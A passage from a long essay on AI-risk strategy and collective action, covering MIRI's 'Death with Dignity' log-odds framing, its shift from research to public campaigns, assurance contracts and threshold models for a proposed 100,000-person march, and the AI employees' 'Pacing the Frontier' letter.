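| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

The table shows why Yudkowsky says he fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, even though he burned himself out to some degree. Effort of the same quality raises the chance of survival much less when it starts at 0.1%. But even a tenth of a percentage point is worth eight million lives in expectation if eight billion people are at risk. Ten bits together would turn a chance of 0.1% into a roughly even chance, though Yudkowsky warned readers not to count on this because he expected bad news to cancel much of the gain.

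One commenter liked the scale because it helps people compare projects even when they disagree about the danger. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 50% and someone who puts it at 1% will disagree about how many percentage points a treaty would add, but they might agree that it would double the odds.

The log-odds scale can mislead people who are choosing between gambles. Suppose one plan gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and a second is equally likely to leave the chance at 0.1% or at 1%, for an overall chance of 0.55%. The second plan is better, but its average log odds are lower, so someone who maximised the average number of bits would choose the first. Defenders of the post said that maximising dignity just meant trying to maximise the probability of survival. If so, people should go by the probability whenever the two measures disagree.

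### Can people do without hope?

*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three ways to keep going when success looks unlikely. You can change your psychology so that long odds don't discourage you, which is ideal but hard. You can change your beliefs and decide that something you do will make survival likely. Or you can change your goal, as Yudkowsky proposed. The old goal, survival, is all or nothing, and he thinks failure is almost certain, but people can make partial progress towards the new one.

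This resembles the product managers' advice to give a team an intermediate goal that it can almost certainly reach. But a team can test whether its sensors work, while nobody can see whether the odds of human survival have changed. One commenter compared the situation to video games that the player always loses in the end. People play these games hard and enjoy them, though the commenter noted that they can see how long they have lasted.

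Another defender thought that people can sense differences in dignity more finely than differences in probability. Two plans may both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%, while one still seems more dignified. This is plausible for questions of honesty, where someone might well recognise that warning people honestly is more dignified than keeping quiet. It is harder to believe that a researcher can use a sense of dignity to judge which of two technical approaches is more likely to work.

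In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, objected to Yudkowsky's phrase "dying with dignity". When he searched for it, he found pages about terminally ill patients ending their lives. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player works out which cards could still save her (her "outs") and plays as if she will draw one. Ladish thought the strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's, but that the words would affect people differently. Thinking about a wonderful future helped him get up in the morning, and he saw no conflict between being hopeful and believing the odds were long.

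Ladish had some evidence that Yudkowsky's pessimism was doing harm. A leading alignment researcher had told him that constantly hearing Yudkowsky say every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. Another reader said the 2022 post had brought them to tears. These are anecdotes, and Ladish did not know how large the effect was or how many people would share his preference.

### Long odds and rash plans

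Yudkowsky expected some readers to conclude that if everyone is going to die anyway, they should bet everything on a clever scheme and ignore the reasons it won't work. He thought that people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes five, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003

or one in 3,000, and she is probably not keeping count. If humanity survives, he thought, it will be because something unexpected goes right and people who kept facing the facts are in a position to use it.

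He also rejected lying to keep people calm. If good people lie whenever it seems useful, nobody can rely on what they say, and they can no longer coordinate with one another. One commenter argued that people should break moral rules if doing so would improve the odds even slightly. The reply was that most people are bad at judging how breaking a rule would affect the odds, and often get even the direction wrong.

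Several readers feared that Ladish's phrase would encourage rash plans. A card player knows her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so a person who plays to the one she can see may destroy others. Doing great damage is also much easier than solving alignment. If one rash plan does enough harm to cancel out fifty good ones, a slogan that inspires forty good plans and one rash one makes things worse. Ladish called the concern legitimate, but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That is limited comfort, since Aum's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

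The same worry came up when Yudkowsky, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an international halt to advanced AI, which governments would enforce by attacking a rogue data centre if necessary. In a discussion of the article, one supporter reminded people that wanting a treaty backed by force does not justify extreme schemes by individuals.

### From research to public warning

By 2024, MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt advanced AI for a very long time, according to its April newsletter (MIRI, 2024). In its strategy update that year, MIRI said it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. It also described itself as a group of people who care about the same problem and should drop any old belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong.

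This attitude makes it easier to admit failure, as Soares did in 2020. It also means that no single failure gives the group a reason to disband, because it can always replace the plan. Continuing is wise only if the next plan is better than what its members could do elsewhere.

The new work reached far more people than the research had. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and their interviews drew millions of views. MIRI says that several members of Congress found the book valuable. Producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned.

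Donors were less enthusiastic. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser aimed for $6 million, including up to $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI reports that it raised just over $1.8 million and secured the whole match. The match required $1.6 million in other gifts, so the $1.8 million must exclude it, which brings the total to about $3.4 million. With the $10 million MIRI expected to have in reserve, this would cover about 20 months of its planned spending of $8 million a year.

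The target was ambitious and donors could see the reserves, so the shortfall doesn't show that they had lost faith. MIRI had said it did not know how many people who funded research would also fund warnings. In a discussion of the appeal, MIRI (2025) acknowledged that outsiders could not judge its new projects well from its past, because it intended to try things it had never done. In 2013, Shulman had wanted to judge MIRI by its record, which was no easier to do twelve years later.

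In August 2026 MIRI held that humanity's best chance of survival was an urgent international pause on frontier AI development. It asked supporters to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others did the same.

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that survival was unattainable, but the book and the fundraiser both say that "the situation is not hopeless", and neither asks people to settle for dignity. MIRI's view of governments had changed in the meantime, and so had its audience. A committed researcher may be able to work on doubling odds of 0.1%, but when MIRI wanted the public's help, it offered a way to succeed.

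### What holds the community together

MIRI's supporters belong to a wider community with its own writings and customs. One of these customs is the Secular Solstice, a winter gathering with songs and speeches. One speech, *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, repeats whole passages of the 2022 post. Another, *Dying Outside Part 2*, recalls Hal Finney, a programmer who kept working after learning he had a fatal disease, and says he "hoped for a miracle, but didn't depend on one". People who hear these speeches together learn how to think about long odds and that everyone around them has heard the same thing.

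The community also respects people for their effort. Yudkowsky told readers that anyone who gains humanity one point of dignity personally earns a hundred, so a person can do well by this standard even if humanity does not. Like the skills and friendships that make a failed project less of a loss, this respect does not depend on success.

Some members have given up a good deal. According to Soares and Yudkowsky's *What does it do to your daily life*, Soares took a two-thirds pay cut when he left the technology industry in 2014. Neither puts money into a retirement account, but they point out that this is weak evidence of what they believe, because they would be financially fine anyway. The pay cut is evidence that Soares was sincere, but not that he was right.

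The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) that requiring sacrifices of members can strengthen a group by keeping out people who would contribute little. Suppose a committed person values belonging to an active group at 10, and a half-hearted one values it at 4. If joining requires a sacrifice equivalent to 6, the first will join and the second won't. Members can then expect more of each other, as hunters in a stag hunt must before they go after the stag.

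Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler's *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003) tested this idea on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not. The AI safety community is mostly secular, which is a reason to doubt that sacrifice alone holds it together. It also doesn't demand much of its members. Yudkowsky warned most people away from work like his and took time off himself, and Karnofsky advises people to give a lot of weight to where they will be happy.

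Jobs and grants probably matter more. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe overlapping communities that sustain themselves through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A student might read about the danger on a forum, get advice on how to work on it, and publish research that the next student reads. This helps explain how the field could grow without any proof that it was succeeding. The same process could sustain a mistaken field, so we can learn little from it about whether the danger is real.

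The field has grown from about 350 people, the number assumed in the microdoom essay, to between 1,000 and 2,000, according to the rough estimate from 2026. MIRI's website now directs visitors to six other organisations that do similar work.

### Relying on one forecaster

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good, argued in 2022 that the community gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's estimates. "Death with Dignity" had caused a great stir although it contained few new arguments, so the critic suspected that readers were moved by Yudkowsky's belief in it. The critic thought Yudkowsky's forecasting record was poor. For example, in his late teens and early twenties, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade.

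The critic had chosen the examples to make a point, and later conceded that they did not fully support the conclusion. Another participant replied that anyone working on a new subject can expect a mixed record, and that people who never make bold claims have no record to criticise. On this view, Yudkowsky was valuable mainly for showing others which ideas to take seriously. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but said that this does not make his probabilities reliable, because someone may be first to notice a danger partly because he is quick to become certain.

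I don't think the two sides disagree very much would be too generous, because the probability matters for what people do.

If the chance of disaster is 99%, only a drastic step such as a global halt may seem worth trying, but at 5% a halt could do more harm than good. If a hundred people say 99% because Yudkowsky does, they add no more evidence than the engineers who copied the first two in line.

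### Failure that nobody notices

MIRI decided for itself that its 2017 research push had failed. Many projects in AI safety may fail without anyone finding out. Luc Brinkman and his co-authors call this hidden failure in *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026). They treat a project's impact as the product of two things:

impact = adoption × effectiveness

Adoption is fairly easy to see from a project's users, citations and funding. Effectiveness is how much the work reduces the danger when people use it. A company that sells something useless will usually run out of customers, but a safety project can have plenty of users even if its effectiveness is zero, or negative, in which case more users increase the danger.

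MIRI's public campaign shows how hard it is to measure the effect of such work. Book sales and interview views measure adoption. In 2025, MIRI said that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and that it still needed to hire someone to measure which of its arguments and methods were working. Even that person could only find out what changes people's minds, not whether changing them makes a catastrophe less likely.

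Brinkman and his co-authors don't conclude that planning is useless. Experts can often give specific reasons why a project won't help, and the paper argues that most people should spend more time considering them. One reader added that far more people are trying to get rich than to reduce this risk, so good opportunities to reduce it may be easier to find.

### The source of the 49% figure

The same essay begins by saying that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. A footnote calls this a paraphrase of an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. By then he was working at the AI company Anthropic.

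The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked Karnofsky whether someone could be 60% confident that a well-defined project would do good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said they were probably "worse than 51/49", and that the chance of doing good would move towards just above 50% as people learned of more considerations. He did not say 49%, but the paraphrase is close and, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

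However, it leaves out that he meant the effect on the whole future, over billions of years. He said that giving out bed nets would also be close to 50/50 by that standard. For work with a smaller aim, he thought 60/40 was more reasonable. Wiblin also thought that most of this work would probably make no difference. If a project has a 90% chance of changing nothing, and the remaining 10% splits 51 to 49, the chance that it does harm is about 5%.

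Karnofsky said alignment research could do harm by drawing people away from a better approach, making them feel safer than they are, or helping a malicious person control a powerful AI. MIRI's warnings may also have had unwanted effects. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the development of advanced AI, partly by getting people interested in it. Altman was hardly a neutral judge, but describing how powerful a dangerous subject could be carries an obvious risk of attracting talented people to it.

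Odds this close to even greatly reduce the value of the work. Suppose a project will either remove or add a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, which is worth 8,000 lives in expectation. At 51 to 49, the project is worth

(0.51 × 8,000) − (0.49 × 8,000) = 160 lives

This is one reason Karnofsky thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on, but not by several orders of magnitude. Jesse Clifton went further and, according to Brinkman et al., stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, in 2025 for similar reasons.

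Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI safety would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better, because individual mistakes partly cancel out in a large group. Suppose each person has a 51% chance of doing some good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, independently of the others. A group of 1,001 people then has about a 74% chance of doing more good than harm overall, and a group of 10,001 has about a 98% chance. But as with the 50 projects on one protein, adding people helps much less if most of them rely on the same assumption, for example that their research won't help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

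## The pledge to march on Washington if 100,000 people sign

A large group can also do things its members can't do separately, such as hold a march that politicians notice. MIRI wants 100,000 people to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. People can pledge to join through *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people sign, because the organisers think that marches "can send the wrong message if they're small".

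If the count reaches 100,000, the organisers will set a date and aim to give at least a month's notice, or less if an emergency pushed the count over. If it never does, they will work on other strategies. They think reaching 100,000 could take months or years, and they have set no deadline.

In early 2026, when the page's designer wrote *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, 711 people had pledged. By 31 May, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target, and 1,896 had signed up for news. In August MIRI was still asking its supporters to pledge.

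### What the condition changes

The pledge is an assurance contract, which changes the odds that people need. In the first stag hunt, with 10 for joint success and 7 for staying out, a hunter needed a 70% chance that the others would join. With an assurance contract she needs no such chance. If the others don't sign, she stays at home and keeps her 7, so signing is worth

10*p* + 7(1 − *p*)

which is at least 7 whatever *p* is. Someone who would march in a crowd of 100,000 but not in a crowd of 50 can sign without guessing how many others will.

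But the condition only helps existing supporters find one another, because someone who would rather stay at home even if 100,000 others marched has no reason to sign.

It also lets people leave the work to others. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a hypothetical town that must build a dike before a river floods. The table gives one resident's payoffs under three rules. If nobody helps, she gets 0.

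| Rule | She helps alone | She and the others help | The others help, she stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | −100 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone comes | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The march works like the second rule. A treaty would protect people who stayed home as well as those who marched, so a purely selfish supporter would stay home and let others march. Tabarrok suggests that altruism or fear of the neighbours' disapproval might bring people to the dike anyway, and many supporters would presumably want to be at a march that size.

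MIRI tells supporters that the condition means "you can be sure your presence will count". It does ensure that nobody travels to Washington for a march that only a handful of people have promised to attend. But one person matters less in a crowd of 100,000 than in a small one, and a single pledge is decisive only if exactly 99,999 other people sign.

Even the third rule, which makes it impossible to benefit without helping, may not get the dike built. Suppose each resident has to walk to the town hall to sign up. If each expects the others not to bother, nobody signs up, just as they all expected.

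### Paying people if the target is missed

Tabarrok's solution, which he calls a dominant assurance contract, is to pay everyone who signed if too few people sign. The economist Arnold Kling quotes Tabarrok's simplest example in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*. Something costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An organiser offers to provide it if all ten pay $80, and otherwise to refund those who paid, with a bonus of, say, $5.

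If the tenth person signs, she gains $20 if the other nine sign and $5 if any of them refuses. If she refuses, she gains nothing either way. She should sign whatever she expects the others to do, so pessimism can no longer make the project fail. If the contract needed only eight of the ten, someone sure that eight others would sign would do better not to sign. But anyone who expected the contract to fail would sign to collect the bonus, which would make failure less likely.

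This relies on the organiser knowing roughly what the project is worth to people. In one version of Tabarrok's model, each person's valuation is private and lies between zero and some maximum. Even if the project costs nothing to provide, the organiser's most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time, and the bonus has to be about as large as the price. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts will seldom raise much money, because it is usually hard to identify many people who value a project above some minimum.

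The experimental evidence is favourable, though much of it is reported by Tabarrok, who invented the contracts. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), he reports that Cason and Zubrickas found in an experiment that his contracts increased the provision of public goods. He has since run laboratory experiments with both of them, and concludes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses work. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* describes a pilot outside the laboratory that used assurance contracts to raise money to pay farmers for managing their land differently.

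Crowdfunding sites fund many projects through ordinary assurance contracts, without the bonus. But backers there often get a product that other people don't, so they have a reason to contribute that marchers lack.

Offering signers a bonus if the pledge fails would fit the march badly. The organisers would need a deadline, because without one the pledge could never officially fail and nobody would get paid. The bonus would also attract people who wanted only the money. In Tabarrok's contract, those people take a risk because they have to pay if the target is met. They wouldn't face that risk here, because nobody can make a person who signed a web page go to Washington.

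### A hundred people in a square

The page's designer particularly wanted to get the count above 1,000, the lowest number at which people might think the march could happen. The designer hoped the count might snowball after that.

The standard model of this kind of snowballing comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, so the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. Those two are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

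If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person whose threshold is 1, the first person breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

More realistic crowds can be just as sensitive. If a share *r* of people has already joined, the share in the next round is *F*(*r*), the share whose threshold is at or below *r*. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When all the thresholds are close to the average, almost nobody riots. As the standard deviation grows, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes about 12.2.

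The outcome also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common. In 37% of them, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. In another 14%, exactly one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. More than half of these crowds therefore produce at most one rioter.

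In these examples everyone follows their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people occasionally act too early or hold back too long. With thresholds at Granovetter's tipping point, only a quarter of their simulated groups of 100 reached nearly full participation when nobody made such errors. All the groups reached it when people erred about 3% of the time, because somebody eventually joined early whenever participation stalled. Larger groups reached it sooner. This is mildly encouraging for organisers, but the groups were already keen, since the average member would join once a quarter of the others had. In less enthusiastic groups, chance sometimes started a cascade but often didn't.

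### Did 1,000 names start a snowball?

Signing the pledge is very different from breaking a window. It takes about 30 seconds and commits nobody to marching in a small crowd, so anyone who would join a march of 100,000 could sign as soon as they heard of the pledge. If supporters don't need to see other names first, reaching 1,000 names wouldn't prompt more of them to sign. Slow growth would then mean that few people had heard of the pledge or that few wanted to march.

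The designer's hope makes more sense if signing takes a little effort, such as walking to the town hall. Suppose a sympathiser minds that effort as much as losing $1, and taking part in a march of 100,000 would be worth $500 to her after travel expenses. If she thinks the pledge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching its target, signing is worth 50 cents to her and she won't bother. If seeing 1,000 names raises her estimate to 1 in 100, signing is worth $5 and she will sign.

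The count did pass 1,000, but it is hard to tell whether that made a difference. It rose by 345, or almost 50%, in three months or more. If it keeps rising by the same number of names over each such period, it will take over 70 years to reach 100,000. If it keeps rising by the same percentage instead, it could get there in about three years. Both projections fit the two counts equally well.

### One large march or a series

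In the discussion under the designer's post, one commenter wanted to start with a march of 10,000 people, which would get into the news and mobilise supporters. The next march might then attract 15,000 and the one after that 20,000. The commenter pointed to Moscow in 2011, where between 50,000 and 100,000 people attended the first big rally against electoral fraud. Up to twice as many came to the second because they had seen that the first was safe.

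The designer first replied that a march of 10,000 would achieve approximately nothing, then withdrew this and argued that a series of marches had too many drawbacks. Finding 10,000 people might take nearly as much work as finding 100,000, and would use up favours from famous people that the organisers could ask for only once. Supporters might agree to one march but feel exhausted at the thought of several. A long-running movement might also drift into general hostility to technology. The designer also noted that the first rally in Moscow was already huge.

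Granovetter's model supports the designer on one point, that a series of marches can stall before it reaches 100,000 people. Suppose 10,000 people will march straight away, 20,000 more will join after seeing a march of 10,000, another 30,000 after seeing 30,000, and a final 40,000 after seeing 60,000. The marches would grow from 10,000 to 30,000, then 60,000, then 100,000. But if the second group needs to see 15,000 people first, the marches never get past 10,000.

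That gap doesn't stop an assurance contract, because all 100,000 people would be willing to march in a crowd of 100,000 and can say so at the start. Such a contract would also let the failed riot go ahead. If all 100 people in the second square could promise to act provided that the other 99 did, every threshold would be met at once.

The commenter's best reply is that marches change people's thresholds, which are fixed in the model. Someone who has never thought about AI won't sign a conditional pledge, but she might see a march of 10,000 people on the news and start to care. If 100,000 people are already willing to march, a single conditional march is the better way to bring them together. Otherwise, someone has to persuade more people first, and a smaller march might help.

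The choice of 100,000 has the same difficulty. One supporter would fly to Washington for a march of that size but not for one of 10,000, and wondered how much seeing the larger number first had influenced this. The organisers could ask each person how large a crowd they would need, then look for the largest march that would meet the requirement of everyone in it. Another suggestion was to keep the pledge for Washington and add smaller ones for other cities.

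### Is there hidden support?

Many people may agree even if few sign. The economist Timur Kuran argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* that people often hide their political opinions to fit in with those around them. An unpopular position can survive because its opponents don't know how many of them there are. Once some of them speak up, others feel safer doing so, and public opinion can change quickly. Kuran has used this to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union were so surprising.

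*Power Lies Trembling* (Ngo, 2025) recounts an example from Kuran. In a 1970s study, 18% of white Americans favoured segregation, but 47% believed that most did. These people might have spoken out sooner if they had known the true figure.

The march's designer hopes for a similar effect on politicians, who might speak more freely about AI if 100,000 people showed them that the worry isn't fringe. A reader of Ngo's essay thought that everyone ignores the danger because they see everyone else ignoring it. Another suspected that people simply dislike making sacrifices now to prevent a future harm, as with climate change. If so, learning what others think would change much less.

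Polls suggest that ordinary voters mostly don't hide their views on superintelligence. In March 2026 the campaign behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* polled 1,004 likely voters, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited for the time being. A campaign's own poll may overstate support for its cause, but people evidently don't mind giving this answer. About 155 million Americans voted in 2024. If 69% of them want a ban, the march needs only about one in a thousand of those supporters. But few people seem willing to travel to Washington over it.

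Voters may underestimate how many others agree with them. To find out, a poll would have to ask them both what they want and what they think most people want. Without such evidence, any failing movement can claim that hidden supporters are about to appear. Kuran's account is more useful for understanding a sudden change afterwards than for predicting one.

### Coups and faith

Ngo's essay applies the same reasoning to coups. He draws on Naunihal Singh's study of Ghana, which had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983. Singh argues that officers mainly want to be on the winning side, so they act more on what they expect others to do than on whom they prefer. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. An officer who doesn't believe the broadcast may still give in if he thinks the other officers will believe it. Jerry Rawlings took power with fewer than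 a dozen armed men, partly because the government looked weak when it broadcast pleas not to cooperate with him.

Everyone can also see the counter on the pledge page and knows that others see the same number, which is currently below 100,000. A coup plotter could claim that the army supported him, but the march's organisers publish a count. This protects supporters from the false confidence that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid, though it may also discourage them.

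Ngo thinks people who face such a decision can't work out what the others will do, because the others are trying to predict them too. Someone deciding whether to join a street protest against a dictator has to reason that if she goes, people like her probably will as well. Her choice is evidence of what they will choose, even though it doesn't cause them to choose it. Ngo calls this a leap of faith and, borrowing from the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, describes three kinds of people who might take it.

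The pragmatist joins when the expected value is high enough. Ngo thinks others can sense that the pragmatist will leave if the calculation changes, so they won't fully rely on her. The knight of resignation expects the worst and fights anyway, much as Yudkowsky recommended in "Death with Dignity". Ngo considers such a person more dependable but unlikely to inspire anyone or to think well about how to win. The knight of faith sees no way to succeed but believes in success anyway. Ngo's examples include Gandhi and Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who returned to Russia.

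Navalny died in a Russian prison, and Ngo admits he has no simple way to tell faith from delusion. He suggests acting out of love for widely shared values rather than out of fear, since other people can recognise those values in themselves. That may make a leader more inspiring, but people have also followed inspiring leaders into disasters.

A conditional pledge is a pragmatic tool that suits a march better than a revolution. The first people to defy a dictator may die, so somebody has to act without assurance. Someone who marches in Washington with too few others loses a weekend and may feel foolish. Six months after publishing the essay, Ngo also expressed doubts about popular revolt, saying that marching against an oppressive government can be admirable but is also "very mob-like" and doesn't ensure that what follows will be better.

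### How many would turn up

Several readers of the designer's post agreed with the cause but had trouble with the promise. One said that even with 30 days' notice, they could attend on fewer than half of days. The designer expected to rearrange other plans for something so important, but thought most people who signed would mean only that they would try to come.

If half of those who signed managed to attend, 100,000 pledges would bring 50,000 marchers. Supporters who foresaw this might stay at home, since they had agreed to join a crowd of 100,000, and the crowd would shrink further. The organisers could protect themselves by waiting for more pledges than they need, or by asking for a deposit, refunded on arrival. Signing currently takes so little effort that one of the first people to sign entered their details twice. A deposit would make a pledge stronger evidence that someone intends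 to march, but it would also put off many of the people the easy sign-up was meant to attract.

Even so, signing it seems to be a bigger commitment than signing an ordinary petition. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, reported more than 29,000 signatures on a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence within days of the statement's publication. The pledge had attracted fewer than a twentieth as many after several months. The statement also had famous backers and did not claim that everyone would die, so having to travel can't explain the whole difference.

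Others questioned the location. One commenter thought people would sign up much faster for a march in San Francisco, where more people already worry about AI. The designer replied that any one city could supply only a few thousand marchers, so most would have to travel anyway, and that Washington is the place to ask for a treaty. At least one critic came to agree.

The organisers' fear of a small march is understandable. The event page for PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty*, which set no minimum turnout, lists seven attendees. A New York vigil inspired by the book lists 24. A commenter objected that Greta Thunberg's school strike for the climate began with one 15-year-old, and that if it had gone nowhere, hardly anyone would have heard of it. That is a fair argument that small protests do little harm. The commenter acknowledged that Thunberg's strike is a biased example, and we can't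 use it to estimate how often small protests grow.

### Whose march would it be?

The organisers introduce the pledge by saying they believe the book's central claim, that superintelligence would kill everyone. One reader who put the probability below 50% might have marched anyway, but didn't want to seem to endorse that belief. The same reader objected to the claim that a ban in one country would not be useful, and thought even a few months' slowdown in the United States could help a great deal if it came at the right time. Another reader had pledged despite disagreeing with the book, but expected the wording to put other people off.

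The designer agreed that a march this large would need to appeal to more people and had suggested "Build an Off Switch" as an alternative. This would ask governments to make it possible to stop AI development later without asking them to stop it now.

But broader wording can put people off too. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI, and expresses mixed feelings about marching with groups that oppose AI for other reasons. *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes* quotes an estimate that about half the participants in his protests come from causes such as opposition to data centres. Those people make the crowd larger, but a politician who sees them may not conclude that 100,000 voters want a treaty.

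Some readers also worried that MIRI was competing with PauseAI, which has more experience of organising protests and, as of February 2026, had not endorsed the march. The rivalry seems mild, since MIRI's website directs visitors to PauseAI and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has spoken at one of Trazzi's protests. One reader wondered whether the page was a serious plan or mainly an answer for people who ask why MIRI isn't organising a march if it thinks everyone will die.

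A narrow demand can attract people outside the movement if they find it reasonable. The novelist Robin Sloan writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would not have joined a general protest against AI. He marched in San Francisco in July 2026 because the demand was itself conditional: each company's chief executive should promise to pause if all the others did.

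## AI company employees and the attempt to slow down together

The march Sloan joined took place on 11 July 2026. Its organisers expected about 200 people from 13 groups and planned to march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wanted each chief executive to promise to pause if the other big companies and China stopped too.

Some of these executives had already come close to saying this. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said there that he would also prefer to go more slowly, but that it would be very hard to enforce such a deal with China. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if they were the only competitors. The protesters wanted more than this because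 neither man had committed to doing what he said he would expect to do.

A firm promise would work like the conditional pledge to march. It would bind a company only if all the others made it too, so a chief executive who was sure that one rival would refuse could promise without expecting to have to stop. Even then, if four companies out of five had promised, everyone would know which one to press. But the promise would have to specify what counts as stopping, which companies are major, and who decides whether China has stopped. Otherwise each company could claim that the others had not done enough.

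### What the letter asked for

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

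Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, said they don't want a pause but want to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also did not say what the tools should be or when anyone should use them, which let people who disagree about a lot sign the same text. For example, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented that he doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world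 might soon urgently want an indefinite ban.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that one of the letter's best features was that it asked for the ability to slow down without asking anyone to use it. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter progress but thought it was far too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could make commuting dramatically better.

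Other critics doubted the signatories' motives. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, saying of the companies' leaders that "they could just stop". Others suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller ones. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. As a Google engineer, he is a decent source on his colleagues' motives, but a weaker one on why two companies endorsed the letter. His reply also does not answer Sinofsky's objection, which fails only if stopping alone would achieve too little or make things worse.

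### How many signed

At the launch, 867 people signed by name and 267 signed anonymously, according to a plain-text copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026). Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared the number of names from each company that evening with the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Names at launch | Names that evening | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
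|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

These shares are rough because the LinkedIn figures include people such as recruiters and sales staff, and some of Google's signatories work outside its AI laboratory. According to Mowshowitz, the most senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The obvious gap was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

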